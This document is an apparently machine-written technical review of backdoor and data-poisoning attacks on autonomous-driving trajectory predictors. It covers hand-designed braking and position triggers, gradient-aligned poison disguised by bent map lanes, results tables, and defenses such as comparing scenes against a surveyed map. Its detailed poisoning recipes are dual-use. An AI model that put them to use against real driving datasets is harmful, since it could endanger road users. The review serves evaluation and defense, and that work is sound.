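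The wider literature on defenses gives reasons for caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defense, while about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run. When they repeated one image-classification experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses. Many defenses also reduced accuracy on models that had no backdoor. Adapted to trajectories, their recommendations and the problems above suggest this protocol:

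1. Before running anything, write the response down as a path and fix the distance that counts as reaching it. Leave out scenes in which the target's real path already comes that close.
2. Train several unpoisoned models from different random starts, and as many poisoned ones. Compute tCA and tASR between pairs of unpoisoned models too, since two clean models also disagree. Report averages and spreads.
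3. Run every test scene with and without the trigger, on both kinds of model. Report all the distances for the most likely forecast as well as for the best of k.
4. Include near misses of the trigger, such as a gentler braking maneuver or the same one from a different position. In *BadDreamer*, the intended rider set off the full attack 86.2% of the time, against 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle.
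5. Use several poisoning rates, some of them below 5%. Abad and colleagues used 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, as well as 0%.
6. For a defense, add its effect on an unpoisoned model, its running time, and a test against an attacker who knows how it works.

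## Testing with hand-designed trigger maneuvers

The simplest way to test whether a type of predictor can learn a backdoor is to write a trigger by hand, poison the training data with it and train the model. Messaoud and colleagues did this with AutoBot on nuScenes. Their triggers are fixed rules for where an extra car, always separate from the target vehicle, drives and how it moves. Other evaluators can therefore copy the triggers without first training a surrogate model.

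### Four kinds of trigger and two responses

The four kinds differ in what the predictor has to pick up on:

- Position: an added car is about 25 m ahead of the target along the lane, or about 25 m behind it.
- Maneuver over time: a car at a random place near the target brakes to a halt, or slows down, speeds up and slows down again.
- Two cars in step: an added car copies the movement of a car that is already in the scene.
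- Position and maneuver combined: a car behind the target brakes to a halt.

The 25 m distance varies slightly from scene to scene, and bends in the road also shift the car sideways. The researchers add random noise to the triggers because no driver can repeat a maneuver exactly. They took the slow-fast-slow pattern from nuScenes by clustering the recorded tracks and picking a rare one.

The two responses are braking and a right turn. In the braking response, the target stays on its recorded path but slows down at a rate that depends on its initial speed. In the right-turn response, only the target's sideways movement changes. All the trigger kinds were compared using the braking response, and only the combined trigger was also paired with the turn.

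### The braking formula

A braking trigger vehicle that starts at speed $v_0$ has covered this distance after $t$ seconds:

$$s(t) = v_0\left(t - \frac{t^2}{2t'}\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le t'$$

Here $t'$ is the car's stopping time, 2 seconds. The first derivative gives the speed, $v_0(1 - t/t')$, which falls linearly to zero. The second gives a constant deceleration of $v_0/t'$, and the car stops after $v_0 t'/2$ meters. From 10 m/s, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 10 m, which is hard braking but well within a normal car's ability.

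Because the stopping time is fixed, a faster car has to brake harder:

| Initial speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s (11 km/h) | 1.5 m/s² | 3 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 7 m/s² | 14 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m/s² | 20 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15 m/s² | 30 m |

An ordinary car on dry asphalt can reach roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so above 60 or 70 km/h the formula describes a maneuver that nobody can drive. This matters little in nuScenes, which consists of city driving, but an evaluator who applied the formula to highway data would be testing triggers that no attacker could perform.

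Capping the deceleration solves that problem, but a full stop may then be too long to fit in the predictor's history. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop. A two-second history covers only the first half, in which the car slows to 10 m/s, and that looks much more like normal driving than a full stop does.

The formula has the opposite weakness at low speed, where the trigger resembles ordinary driving. At 3 m/s, the trigger is a car rolling gently to a stop, as cars do at red lights.

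### Position alone and maneuver alone

An unpoisoned AutoBot has a clean error of 3.5 m ADE and 7.8 m FDE, and its forecasts are about 8.4 m ADE and 21 m FDE away from the braking response. A working backdoor should bring the distance to the braking response close to the clean error without raising the clean error. That distance never reaches zero. With the combined trigger, it stayed above 2 m even when every training scene was poisoned, possibly because the response depends on each target's speed and path.

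The table gives ADE and FDE in meters:

| Trigger | Distance to response, 10% poison | Distance to response, 30% poison | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 25 m ahead | 5.6 / 12.9 | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9.0 |
| Car 25 m behind | 5.9 / 13.7 | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9.0 |
| Car braking at a random place | 6.4 / 15 | 4.1 / 8.8 | 5.2 / 11.9 (at 30%) |
| Slow-fast-slow pattern | – | 2.9 / 4.9 | 3.8 / 8.7 (at 30%) |
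| Two cars in step | 2.9 / 8.4 | 2.4 / 8.2 | within 0.05 / 0.07 of the baseline (at 10%) |

At 10% poisoning, the position triggers move the forecast only part of the way to the braking response. At 30%, the model learns the link, but its error on clean scenes also grows. Messaoud and colleagues explain that ordinary scenes often have a car in the same place but the target does not brake, so the model can't distinguish these scenes from the poisoned ones.

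The poisoning rate matters a lot when the trigger also occurs in ordinary traffic. As an invented example, suppose the trigger is a car about 25 m behind the target, and 20% of clean scenes also have a car there. At 10% poisoning, 100 training scenes include 10 poisoned ones and 18 clean ones with a car in that place. The target brakes in 10 of these 28 scenes, or 36%, so a normal forecast is still the better guess. At 30% poisoning, it brakes in 30 of 44, or 68%, and braking becomes the better guess. The model then makes wrong forecasts for the clean scenes with a car in that place, which raises the clean error.

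The braking trigger did worst, probably for the same reason. Cars in a city often slow down and stop, and at low speeds the formula produces stops like these. At 30% poisoning, the clean error rose by half, from 3.5 m to 5.2 m, which a victim with any baseline should notice.

The slow-fast-slow pattern also appears at random places around the target, yet AutoBot learned it much better and with a smaller increase in clean error. Random position alone therefore doesn't explain why the braking trigger failed. The slow-fast-slow pattern is also rare in the data and always the same, whereas the braking pattern changes with speed. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The drawback of a constant pattern is that an attacker has to drive it at a fixed speed, whatever the surrounding traffic is doing.

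### Two cars in step

Messaoud and colleagues say that the model's error with the two-car trigger is very low. The trigger has the best ADE figures in the table, but not the best FDE figures. At 30% poisoning, the forecast ends 8.2 m from where the attacker wants it, compared with 6 m for the position triggers and 4.9 m for the slow-fast-slow pattern. The final position would matter to an attacker who wants the automated vehicle to predict that the car ahead will be stationary in six seconds.

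The figures for this trigger are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that at 10% poisoning, the ADE on triggered data deviates by no more than 0.02 m. If that means from the clean baseline, the ADE should be about 3.5 m, but the paper then reports it improving from 2.9 m to 2.4 m as poisoning rises to 30%. The two-car result is best treated as a sign that AutoBot can learn relations between vehicles, not as a measurement of how well it learns them.

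The researchers did not pursue this trigger, because the attacker would need two cars driving in step near the victim. It is also unclear whether the model learned the coordination at all. The trigger adds a car to the scene, and the model may be responding to the extra car or to one of the two movements. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* gives a reason to suspect this. In that work, a driving policy poisoned to react when two cars pass it simultaneously also reacted when only one car passed. The policy's observations are very similar in the two situations, so it learned a looser rule than the attacker intended.

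In one attack on a model that chooses actions, the attackers kept near misses from activating the backdoor by adding "patch trajectories" to the training data. These resemble the trigger without fulfilling it and are labeled with the correct action. The attackers found them by scoring each recorded trajectory by how far it is from satisfying the trigger's formal definition. The same method would work for trajectory predictors. An evaluator should therefore test a two-car trigger with each car alone as well as both together. If one car alone activates the backdoor, the attack is much easier than the trigger's definition suggests.

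### The combined trigger at 5%

For the remaining experiments, the researchers used the combined trigger, a car that brakes behind the target. One driver can perform this maneuver, and it is rare in ordinary data. If one ordinary scene in 500 contains something similar, about 96% of the scenes with the pattern are poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, so the model sees few training examples that contradict the link.

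At 5% poisoning, the poisoned model's forecasts on triggered scenes were already about as close to the braking response as an unpoisoned model's forecasts are to the real path on clean scenes. Its error on clean scenes rose by less than a meter.

To check that the forecasts had really changed, Messaoud and colleagues also measured how far they moved away from the target's real path:

| Response, at 5% poisoning | Error against the real path, before | With the trigger |
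|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.5 m ADE, 8.1 m FDE | 6.7 m ADE, 16.4 m FDE |
| Right turn | 3.5 m ADE, 8 m FDE | 4.6 m ADE, 11.7 m FDE |

The braking results are strong evidence that the trigger makes the poisoned model predict the braking response. An unpoisoned model's forecast is 3.5 m from the real path and 8.4 m from the braking response. With the trigger present, the poisoned model's forecast is 6.7 m from the real path and about 3.5 m from the braking response.

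The result for the turn response is less clear. The forecast is about as close to the turn as a clean forecast is to the real path, but it is also only 4.6 m from the real path. One reason may be that the turn is a smaller change than braking. Among five forecasts from an unpoisoned model, the closest averaged 2.7 m from the turn response and 3.3 m from the braking response. The final error against the real position grew by 3.7 m, about the width of a lane, which may still be enough to matter to a planner.

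Further poisoning achieved little. When AutoBot output five forecasts and the researchers scored the best one, going from 10% to 30% poisoning brought the forecasts 0.4 m closer to the braking response and hardly changed the result for the turn. For the turn, error on clean data rose sharply only at about 70% poisoning, far more than an attacker would need, because the model then had too little normal driving data to learn from.

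The researchers tested only the combined trigger at 5%, so their data don't show that the other kinds fail there. The test triggers came from the same rule as the training triggers, with the same kind of noise, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a human driver who brakes a little late or from the wrong distance. The researchers also give no figure in the text for how far an *unpoisoned* model's forecast moves away from the real path when the braking car appears.

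### Why a car behind the target works

Messaoud and colleagues call a car that stops 25 m behind the target non-causal, because it has almost no effect on what the target does next. They expected a car ahead to affect the forecast more, but at 10% poisoning the two triggers worked almost equally well. The forecast was 5.6 m from the attacker's chosen response with the car ahead and 5.9 m with the car behind. Tests that add cars only where they would plausibly interact with the target would miss non-causal triggers.

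AutoBot has no built-in rule about which vehicles can affect the target. In the poisoned data, a car braking behind the target predicts that the target will brake, so using this correlation lowers the training error even though it does not hold in real traffic.

A predictor that would learn from clean data to ignore irrelevant vehicles would still learn the trigger from poisoned data, because there the trigger vehicle's motion helps predict the target's future. Only a restriction that doesn't come from the recorded futures could prevent this, such as a rule that gives no weight to vehicles behind the target. But drivers sometimes react to vehicles behind them, for example by moving over for a tailgater or an ambulance, so the rule would make predictions somewhat less accurate. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from using a trigger vehicle that brakes in front of the target.

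### How unpoisoned predictors react to irrelevant vehicles

Researchers who weren't studying attacks have found the same weakness in clean models. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested models that predict the recording vehicle's path in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that influenced the driver. A road user marked by even one person counted as causal, so that the rest would be safe to remove. On average, only 13% were causal. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran the models again.

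After the deletion, the average per-scene change in minADE was 25% to 38% of the original average minADE, depending on the model. A predictor that had learned what matters should have given almost the same forecasts. The error barely changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a meter in some and by up to 8 m in a few. MultiPath++'s forecasts improved in 43% of scenes.

These shifts mostly cancel out. Removing all the irrelevant traffic raised clean predictors' average minADE over the dataset by only 2% to 8%. This is a rough substitute for the control that the backdoor experiment lacks. In Messaoud and colleagues' test, the average error against the real path rose much more, by 91% for braking and 31% for the turn. The comparison is loose because one test deletes many cars and the other adds one, and the datasets and metrics differ, but it makes general fragility an unlikely explanation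 for the braking result.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. One is overfitting, as models that had overfitted their training data were more sensitive to the deletions. Such a model might, for example, use the number of parked cars in a distant lot as a clue. Another is that some models seem to infer where the road is from the positions of other cars instead of from the map. The evidence for this is that some forecasts did not follow the road layout after the deletions. Training on more data reduced the sensitivity, and so did randomly dropping stationary vehicles during training.

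A more recent analysis looks at single vehicles. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, estimated how much each surrounding vehicle helps or harms a forecast, using Shapley values. The method adds a vehicle to many random subsets of the others, records how the error changes each time, and averages the changes. For the predictor QEANet on nuScenes, a few vehicles helped and many did harm:

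| Vehicles shown to QEANet | minADE_10 |
|---|---|
| None except the target | 1.12 m |
| All | 1.05 m |
| Only those that help | 0.96 m |

Showing the model all the traffic improved the forecast by about 6%, and hiding the vehicles that made the forecast worse would have improved it by another 9%. Nobody could hide only those vehicles on the road, because identifying them requires knowing what actually happens next.

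They also trained the same network five times from different random starts. A single trained model was consistent about which vehicles helped it, but the five models disagreed nearly as much as if they had chosen at random. On the much larger Waymo dataset, the harmful vehicles mattered far less. The predictor MTR had a minADE of 0.700 m with all vehicles and 0.695 m with only the helpful ones. Deleting the road users that Roelofs and colleagues classed as non-causal still changed the error of MTR by 12.7% and that of the predictor EDA by 17.0%, compared with 61.7% and 72.7% for deleting the causal ones.

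An evaluator could use this disagreement between training runs to help tell whether a model's reaction to a car behind the target is an accident of one run or something it learned from the data. If the evaluator retrains the model on the same data from several random starts, an accidental reaction should appear in only some runs, while a planted one should appear in all of them. A natural regularity in the data would also cause the reaction in every run, so the test would narrow the possible causes but not prove that anyone planted the link. No one has tried this test on a poisoned predictor.

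Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) dispute the size of this weakness in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. They object that the people who labeled scenes for *Causal Agents* were not expected to follow chains of influence. For the last driver in a queue of five cars, the labelers would mark only the car directly ahead as relevant, although the driver would soon have to react if the first car braked. Deleting the "irrelevant" cars would then change what a real driver does, and a good predictor ought to change its forecast.

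They also object to deleting all irrelevant road users at once, since several may matter together even if none matters alone. To check this, they simulated groups of 8 to 18 pedestrians and reran each scene with pedestrians removed to see what changed. A simulated pedestrian often behaved differently once more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbors were gone. Measured against these true effects, recent predictors were already partly resilient to irrelevant neighbors but had more trouble with indirect influence.

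These objections weaken the 25% to 38% figures but not the backdoor result. The trigger is a single car braking behind the target, not part of a queue in front of it, and the poisoned model produces the response the attacker chose. The clean-model studies seem to show that predictors have learned roughly which vehicles matter, with many errors, and that more data makes the errors smaller. More data may not make a planted link between trigger and response harder to learn, because the poisoned examples, unlike the natural errors, are consistent.

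### Wayformer, Argoverse 2 and newer models

The same group has since extended the study beyond one network and one dataset in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* (*IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, 2025). The paper tests AutoBot and Wayformer on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, using spatial, kinetic (braking), coordinated and composite triggers, which correspond to the four kinds above. It concludes that poisoning 5% of the training samples can reliably hijack the forecasts. It also proposes a defense that filters out vehicles with unusually high attention weights.

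Both additions make the finding more general. AutoBot alternates between attention over time and attention between vehicles, while Wayformer combines its inputs early. If both models learn the triggers, the alternating design is not the cause. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of history, so a two-second braking maneuver fills only part of the track the predictor receives.

The article's abstract states the conclusion but gives no error figures and does not say which triggers succeeded at 5%. An evaluator who wants to use the Wayformer result as a benchmark needs separate figures for each trigger, dataset and model, because in the earlier study the choice of trigger could determine whether the attack worked.

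Messaoud and colleagues ran no planner, so the closest evidence on the automated vehicle's own path comes from *BadDreamer*, which poisoned a video model. The attackers froze that model and trained a separate module on clean driving data to choose the car's path from the model's internal representation. With 5% poisoning and the delivery rider visible in all four input frames, the rider vanished from 92.5% of the forecasts. In 90.3% of cases, the module chose a path that kept the car going when it should have slowed, yielded or stopped. Both failures occurred in 86.2% of cases.

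This supports the concern that a poisoned forecast can mislead a planner trained on clean data, but the backdoor may not explain all of the dangerous driving. If all three rates refer to the same clips, the rider stayed visible in 7.5% of them, and the car still drove on in more than half of those. Measuring how much of the dangerous driving the backdoor caused would require running the path module with an unpoisoned forecaster. A planner fed by a trajectory predictor also receives explicit positions and probabilities, which it can check against the map and the target vehicle's current motion.

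## Testing with optimized poison disguised by the road layout

Hand-written triggers leave a visible clue in the training data because the target vehicle brakes or turns for no reason. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues designed their attack to hide that clue. An optimizer slightly changes a car's past path. The attacker gives the car a false future path, then bends the lanes on the map so that this path seems to follow the road.

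Messaoud and colleagues made one car brake to change the forecast for another. This attack instead puts the trigger in the target vehicle's own past path. On the road, the attacker would drive the target vehicle, and the automated vehicle would misjudge where the attacker was going.

### From IMPOSITION to the 2024 version

The trigger in *IMPOSITION* was a group of surrounding cars whose behavior was copied from the training data. Such a trigger looks natural because it has already occurred in real traffic, but this also means it can occur by chance. An attacker needs several cars in the right places to produce it on demand.

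The November 2023 rewrite, which became the CVPR paper, replaces the scenario with a computed change to one car's path, by default the car nearest the automated vehicle. It also introduces bent lanes. The researchers present the result partly as a robustness test, a way to find the worst accidental correlation a predictor could pick up from its data.

### How the attack builds a poisoned scene

| Symbol | Meaning |
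|---|---|
| $X$, $Y$ | The target vehicle's recorded past path and recorded future |
| $\delta(X)$ | The altered past path, which is the trigger |
| $Y^*$ | The false future |
| $\ell$, $\gamma(\ell)$ | The lanes, stored as points, and the same lanes after bending |
| $F$, $\theta$ | The predictor and its weights |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | The forecasting error that training tries to reduce |

The altered path comes from research on test-time attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) showed that moving a car's past positions by at most 1 m can mislead an unpoisoned predictor. In one example, a car changes lanes and its altered path still looks natural, but the model predicts that it will go straight. However, *AdvDO* (2022) reported that one of that paper's methods produced paths that a car could not physically follow in more than 10% of cases.

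Pourkeshavarz and colleagues therefore borrow the kinematic bicycle model from *AdvDO* as a constraint. It treats a car as two wheels on a rigid frame, which limits how sharply the path can turn. Within this limit, an optimizer searches for the change that most increases the error of a surrogate model. The error can be ADE, FDE or the average sideways deviation to the left or right.

The attacker then assigns the false future, for example a turn toward the automated vehicle. On a straight road that would look wrong, so the attacker shifts the lane points sideways:

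$$(x,\,y)\;\rightarrow\;(x,\;y+f(x-r))$$

Here $x$ is the position along the road, $r$ is where the bend starts, and $f$ sets how far each point moves. Suppose the target drives straight at 10 m/s and its false future drifts left, passing through (10, 0.4), (20, 1.6) and (30, 3.6) in meters. If $f$ moves the lane's center line left by 0.4, 1.6 and 3.6 m at those distances, the false future runs exactly along it, and a reviewer would see a car following a gentle curve.

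The attack accepts a bend only if the false future stays on the road and points along the lane. It also moves other cars on the bent lanes and shortens trajectories that are too long for a car to cover on the new curve.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) introduced the bending method in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* to test ordinary predictors. They could alter more than 60% of benchmark scenes so that a predictor's forecast left the road.

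### Why aligned gradients plant the link

The attacker has to choose the bends before the victim trains, but their value depends on the model that comes out of training. This gives an objective with two levels:

$$\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(\delta(X),\ell;\,\theta(\gamma)),\,Y^*\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\gamma)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum\mathcal{L}\big(F(X,\gamma(\ell);\,\theta),\,Y\big)$$

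The right side describes the victim, who trains on data with bent lanes and gets weights $\theta(\gamma)$. The left side describes the attacker, who wants this model to forecast $Y^*$ when it receives the altered path on unbent lanes. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every bend the attacker considers.

The researchers approximate it by comparing two gradients on the surrogate. A gradient lists how the error changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights a small step against it. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the ordinary training error on the poisoned data, and $g_{\text{att}}$ the gradient of the attacker's error, meaning the distance between the forecast for a triggered scene and $Y^*$. The attack adjusts the bends to reduce

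$$\mathcal{A}=1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{att}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{att}}\rVert}$$

This is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. With a small step size $\eta$, one training step changes the attacker's error by about $-\eta\,(g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{att}})$. If the gradients point the same way, every step the victim takes to fit the training data also trains the model to give the attacker's response, and nothing unusual need appear in the training loss.

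For example, a model with two weights might have $g_{\text{att}}=(3,4)$. If the training data produce the gradient $(4,-3)$, its dot product with $g_{\text{att}}$ is $12-12=0$, and a training step leaves the attacker's error unchanged. If the bends shift the training gradient to $(4,3)$, the dot product is $12+12=24$, $\mathcal{A}$ falls to 0.04, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the attacker's error by about 0.24.

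A few poisoned scenes can influence training on a large dataset because the gradients of ordinary scenes mostly cancel out once the model fits them, while those of the poisoned scenes keep pointing in one direction. But the approximation holds only near the weights where the attacker computed it, and training moves the weights far from there. The attack therefore periodically retrains the surrogate on the current poison before adjusting the bends further.

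This recipe closely follows *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), an attack on image classifiers that also combines gradient matching, selection of the examples to poison, and retraining. *Sleeper Agent* never puts the trigger into the training images, and it was the first attack of that kind to work on networks trained from scratch.

### Does the trigger appear in the training data?

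A defender who wants to screen the data needs to know whether the altered path is in it, and the paper gives three different accounts of what a poisoned scene contains:

| Part of the paper | Past path | Future | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of the attack | altered | false | bent |
| Step-by-step algorithm | recorded | false | bent |
| Equations for the victim's training | recorded | recorded | bent |

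In the overview's account, the model trains on examples where an altered path is followed by a curve on a bent road. It might learn to associate the curve with the altered path instead of the bend, and then forecast a curve when that path appears on a straight road. This mechanism is easy to understand, and a defender could in principle find the trigger by studying the tracks.

Under the other two accounts, the training data do not contain the trigger, as in *Sleeper Agent*. They contain only cars driving normally on roads with the wrong shape. The model still learns to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen prediction, because the optimizer picked bends whose weight updates produce that link. Screening the past paths for a trigger would therefore find nothing.

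The researchers write that the triggers are not directly observable in the training set, which fits the second and third rows. But in the supplement they attribute the weak effect of smoothing the training tracks partly to the triggers' resemblance to normal trajectories, which makes sense only if the triggers are in the data. A defender should plan for both triggers that appear in the training data and triggers that don't.

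### Results for different surrogates and victims

In the main experiments the surrogate and the victim are always different networks. At a 5% poisoning rate, the results were as follows, with ADE in meters:

| Victim | Surrogate | Unpoisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | tCA | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes** | | | | | | |
| LaPred | PGP | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89.13% | 76.98% |
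| PGP | LaPred | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91.01% | 74.21% |
| **Argoverse** | | | | | | |
| HiVT | TNT | 0.66 | 0.82 | 3.54 | 94.86% | 91.00% |
| HiVT | MMTransformer | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.30% | 91.11% |
| HiVT | LaneGCN | 0.66 | 0.88 | 3.43 | 94.06% | 90.88% |
| TNT | HiVT | 0.95 | 2.09 | 2.83 | 73.16% | 88.22% |
| TNT | MMTransformer | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92.01% | 90.74% |
| TNT | LaneGCN | 0.95 | 1.32 | 2.76 | 89.46% | 87.39% |
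| MMTransformer | HiVT | 0.70 | 1.39 | 3.16 | 84.21% | 78.55% |
| MMTransformer | TNT | 0.70 | 1.56 | 2.91 | 80.37% | 77.89% |
| MMTransformer | LaneGCN | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82.40% | 79.99% |
| LaneGCN | HiVT | 0.71 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 87.00% | 83.65% |
| LaneGCN | TNT | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86.46% | 89.24% |
| LaneGCN | MMTransformer | 0.71 | 1.01 | 3.48 | 88.02% | 88.23% |

The poison transfers well. For each Argoverse victim, the choice of surrogate changes tASR by less than six points. An attacker apparently doesn't need to guess the victim's architecture, so keeping it secret is a poor defense.

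The claim that the attack is unnoticeable is less well supported. MMTransformer's clean error roughly doubles whichever surrogate is used, which a developer would notice by comparing it with the published score. Even in the best case, HiVT's error rises by 14%, from 0.66 to 0.75 m. That is worse than an unpoisoned LaneGCN at 0.71 m, so a developer who chose HiVT for its accuracy would have reason to investigate.

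Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also point out that HiVT is both the most accurate Argoverse model and the most vulnerable. The four models don't show a general link between accuracy and vulnerability, because MMTransformer is the second most accurate and the least affected. Four models would also be too few to establish such a link.

### How much of the error comes from the poison?

The paper doesn't report the unpoisoned models' average error on triggered scenes, so the gap between 0.66 m and 3.67 m for HiVT combines the effects of the poison and the altered path.

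The published success rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the 3 m gap comes from the poison. At the stricter 2 m threshold, success for HiVT is about 85% to 89%, depending on how one resolves the conflicting figures in the supplement. If the poisoned model did no better on average than the unpoisoned one on the remaining scenes, its average error on triggered scenes was higher by at least 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 m. The poison would then account for more than half of the gap, and the altered path alone could account for up to 1.3 m.

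For TNT with HiVT as the surrogate, much of the damage occurs even without the trigger. The poisoned model's error is 2.09 m without the trigger and rises to only 2.83 m with it. General damage can count as success because tASR compares the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, not with itself without the trigger. Based on tCA, about 27% of clean scenes got worse by 0.5 m or more, so general damage probably explains at most 27 points of the 88% success rate. The researchers suggest that TNT had trouble learning the samples HiVT generated.

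The tables don't show how far the forecasts are from the false future, so the results are weak evidence that the attacker can choose where the forecast goes.

### What the attacker has to know

The researchers varied the attacker's knowledge for two of the victims:

| The attacker has | HiVT: tCA / tASR | MMTransformer: tCA / tASR |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's architecture and all the data (gray-box) | 97.88% / 96.21% | 89.43% / 85.89% |
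| A different architecture and all the data | 95.30% / 91.11% | 84.21% / 78.55% |
| A different architecture and 80% of the data | 93.63% / 90.88% | 78.16% / 79.69% |
| A different architecture and 50% of the data | 83.28% / 86.13% | 70.61% / 72.37% |

In the gray-box case, the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim but different random seeds and parameters. Sharing the architecture raises attack success by five to seven points. A company that uses a public architecture should probably assume this case, since an attacker can try the popular ones.

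Halving the attacker's data reduces stealth more than success, with tCA falling by 12 to 14 points and tASR by 5 to 6. The paper doesn't state whether the 5% poisoning rate applies to the whole training set or only to the attacker's half. If it applies only to the half, 2.5% of the victim's training data was poisoned, a lower rate than any the trajectory studies report. The fall in tCA makes this unlikely, since less poison should do less damage to clean forecasts.

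Choosing which scenes to poison matters too. The attack picks scenes with large gradients, because these change the weights most during training. At a 5% rate, this raised tASR over random choice by these amounts:

| Victim | Random scenes | Scenes with large gradients |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 86.12% | 91.11% |
| TNT | 83.67% | 90.74% |
| MMTransformer | 70.23% | 79.99% |
| LaneGCN | 70.69% | 89.24% |

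Scenes with large gradients tend to be ones the surrogate predicts badly, such as sudden turns. The poison may therefore collect in unusual scenes, where a reviewer already expects odd trajectories. Nobody has checked which scenes the selection picks.

Most of these networks take the map as lists of points. To test whether the attack transfers to models that take it as an image, the researchers designed poison with PGP and used it against Trajectron++ and AgentFormer on nuScenes. They report high tCA and tASR at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, with attack success rising and clean accuracy falling as the rate increased. This transfer is not very surprising, because a bent lane also looks bent in an image, and both models still receive the target's past path as coordinates.

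### Could anyone drive this trigger?

Adding more attacking cars makes the attack more reliable but easier to detect. With four cars instead of one, HiVT's tASR rises from 91.11% to 98.02%, while its tCA drops from 95.30% to 71.34%.

Even one car may be hard to drive accurately enough to produce the trigger. Messaoud and colleagues' braking maneuver follows one formula that a driver could practice. Here the trigger $\delta(X)$ depends on the path the car would otherwise have taken, so it can differ from scene to scene. The attacker would need to compute a small change for the current traffic and then steer it accurately. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (Zheng, 2023) raises the related objection that earlier path-based attacks may be dangerous to carry out and so unattractive to an attacker.

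The supplement tests one kind of inaccuracy by adding random noise to the test scenes, with a spread taken from clusters of Argoverse trajectories. In its table, the attack's success rate falls from 95.30% to 90.46%. If the table has swapped its tCA and tASR values, the rate falls from 91.11% to 83.37%. The attack would remain effective in either case.

Random noise is an easy test because random errors partly average out, whereas a driver who starts a movement late shifts every later position in the same direction. A better test would delay the whole altered path by a few tenths of a second, or scale it up or down, and then measure the attack's success again. Nobody has tested the trigger with a real car.

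### Two experiments with the same results

These are the success rates that the November 2023 text repeats across its experiments on the number of attacking cars and on the poisoning rate:

| tASR reported for | HiVT | TNT | MMTransformer | LaneGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cars, and also 10% poison | 94.29% | 92.65% | 80.07% | 90.37% |
| 3 cars, and also 20% poison | 95.47% | 95.78% | 84.63% | 91.58% |
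| 4 cars, and also 50% poison | 98.02% | 96.22% | 87.27% | 93.23% |

The clean accuracies do differ (LaneGCN's tCA is 69.20% with four cars and 42.1% at 50% poison), which suggests that the researchers ran both experiments and someone later pasted one set of success rates over the other.

The poisoning-rate table is probably the one with the pasted numbers. At a 10% poisoning rate, it lists LaneGCN's success rate as 83.66% with randomly chosen scenes and 90.37% with scenes that have large gradients. The same two numbers also appear side by side in the table on attacking cars, where 83.66% is a tCA. A tCA fits there because that table pairs tCA with tASR, whereas the poisoning-rate table contains only success rates.

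If so, the results for several cars still hold, but the table's success rates for large-gradient scenes are unreliable above 5% poison, so the comparison between random and gradient-based selection is reliable only at 5%. The main result is unaffected because it comes from a separate table.

The supplement to the CVPR version covers neither experiment, and the proceedings record for Pourkeshavarz and colleagues lists no correction. Anyone citing success rates at 10% or more should first compare them with the tables in the proceedings paper.

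### Comparing the lanes with the original map

The disguise works on a reviewer who looks at one scene at a time. Bahari and colleagues argue that their bent scenes are realistic because similar roads exist in the real world, but those roads may not exist where the scenes were recorded. Comparing a scene with a surveyed map of its location could therefore reveal the altered road.

A developer with a trusted copy of the publisher's map can easily check each training scene by measuring how far the lanes around the target vehicle are from the lanes in that copy. To disguise a false change into the next lane, the attacker has to move the road by about a lane's width (3.7 m). Surveyed maps are far more accurate than that, so even a loose tolerance of half a meter should catch the shift. The attack also moves other cars along with the lanes, so their tracks would differ from the original data too.

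How easily the attacker can avoid this check depends on how the dataset stores its maps. In nuScenes and the first Argoverse dataset, prediction scenes share maps of whole city areas, and software cuts out the relevant lanes when it loads a scene. Bending a road in a shared map would change it for every scene recorded there, so the attacker would more likely distribute a converted copy with the lanes already cut out. Argoverse 2 stores a separate map file with each scenario, so the attacker could bend a road in one file without changing the others. A developer could then detect the change, even without the original map, by comparing that file with those of other scenarios from the same street.

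The check fails when there is no trustworthy reference. A supplier who provides both the map and the recordings could bend them in the same way so that they still match, and some systems infer lanes from their sensors and have no surveyed map. A few mismatches are normal because roads change when they are repainted. Converted datasets often re-center each scene on the target vehicle and discard its city coordinates, in which case the developer has to use the scene's identifier to find the original.

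Bent lanes also don't prove an attack, because a careful developer might add them on purpose. Bahari and colleagues cut off-road forecasts by 30% to 40% by training on scenes like these. The developer should record which scenes they altered, or the attacker's scenes could go unnoticed among them.

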